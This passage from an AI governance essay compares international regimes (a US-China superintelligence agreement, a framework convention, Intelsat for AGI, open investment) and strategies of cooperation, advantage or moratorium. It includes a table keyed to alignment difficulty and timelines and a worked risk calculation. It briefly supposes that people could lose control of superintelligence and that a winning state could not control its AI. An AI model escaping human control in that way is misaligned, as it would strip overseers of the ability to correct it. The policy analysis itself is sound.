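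The best hope would be a simpler version of the superintelligence agreement. The United States and China could stop their largest training runs, close the research programmes that support them, and admit inspectors to the biggest data centres. They would leave the approved lists, the smaller sites and most other countries for later. Only two governments would need to agree to begin, which matters a great deal when time is short, but they would be deciding for everyone else.

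The framework convention would work much better if decisive advantage were still far off. States could sign protocols as they learned more, and the convention could give countries such as Kenya or Brazil a say that the other designs do not. Intelsat for AGI would also be less worrying, because its members could renegotiate before the United States became strong enough to ignore them. A strict ban would have greater drawbacks and be harder to maintain, since it might have to last for decades.

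If nobody can gain a decisive advantage, as James Fearon and other sceptics believe, a monopoly on AGI would concentrate power for little reason. Open investment would do the least harm if it proved unnecessary, since it changes so little. The convention could still help to spread the benefits of AI. MIRI's researchers would still want their ban, because they mainly fear that people will lose control of superintelligence, which could happen even if no country dominated the others.

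### Cooperation, advantage or a moratorium

People who try to influence AI policy usually favour one of three broader strategies. Cooperative development means regulating several developers and using AI to build defences before dangerous systems spread. Strategic advantage means helping one country or a small alliance win. A global moratorium means stopping the most dangerous work everywhere until it is safer. Open investment and the framework convention mostly fit cooperative development, and the superintelligence agreement is a moratorium. Intelsat for AGI combines cooperation among allies with trying to stay ahead of everyone else.

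The choice between regimes depends heavily on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. If present methods, or modest improvements on them, can make AI do what its developers intend, cooperation has a good chance of working, because many companies could then use trustworthy systems for defence. If alignment needs fundamentally new ideas, it hardly matters who wins, because the winner could not control its AI.

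| | Transformative AI within five years | In five to 20 years | In more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is fairly easy** | Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| **Alignment is moderately hard** | Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperation or advantage | Cooperation |
| **Alignment is very hard** | Moratorium | Usually a moratorium | Cooperation, while research continues |

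The conditions favouring each regime are only roughly defined. More time favours cooperation because it lets governments build institutions and researchers look for safer methods. With very little time, the temptation to race is strong, and even obedient AI could help people make weapons before anyone had a defence. A hostile rival, or weapons that are much easier to use than to stop, would strengthen the case for seeking an advantage. Such weapons could also strengthen the case for a moratorium if people trusted no government to hold them.

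This ranking assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts with no preference between them. Both assumptions favor the moratorium, which would be the safest if it worked but is the hardest to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 30%, that a successful moratorium would reduce it to 5%, and that successful cooperation would reduce it to 20%. The moratorium would then be the better goal only if its chance of success were more than two-fifths of cooperation's. If cooperation had a 50% chance, the moratorium would need more than a 20% chance.

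The consequences of failure also differ among the three regimes. A moratorium that stopped careful developers but missed reckless ones could be worse than none. Racing to win could start an unplanned arms race, and would make it much harder to persuade rivals to cooperate later if alignment turned out to be difficult. Cooperation is the easiest to abandon for something stricter. But if the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right about 2027, a government that starts with cooperation has very little time to find out whether it is working.
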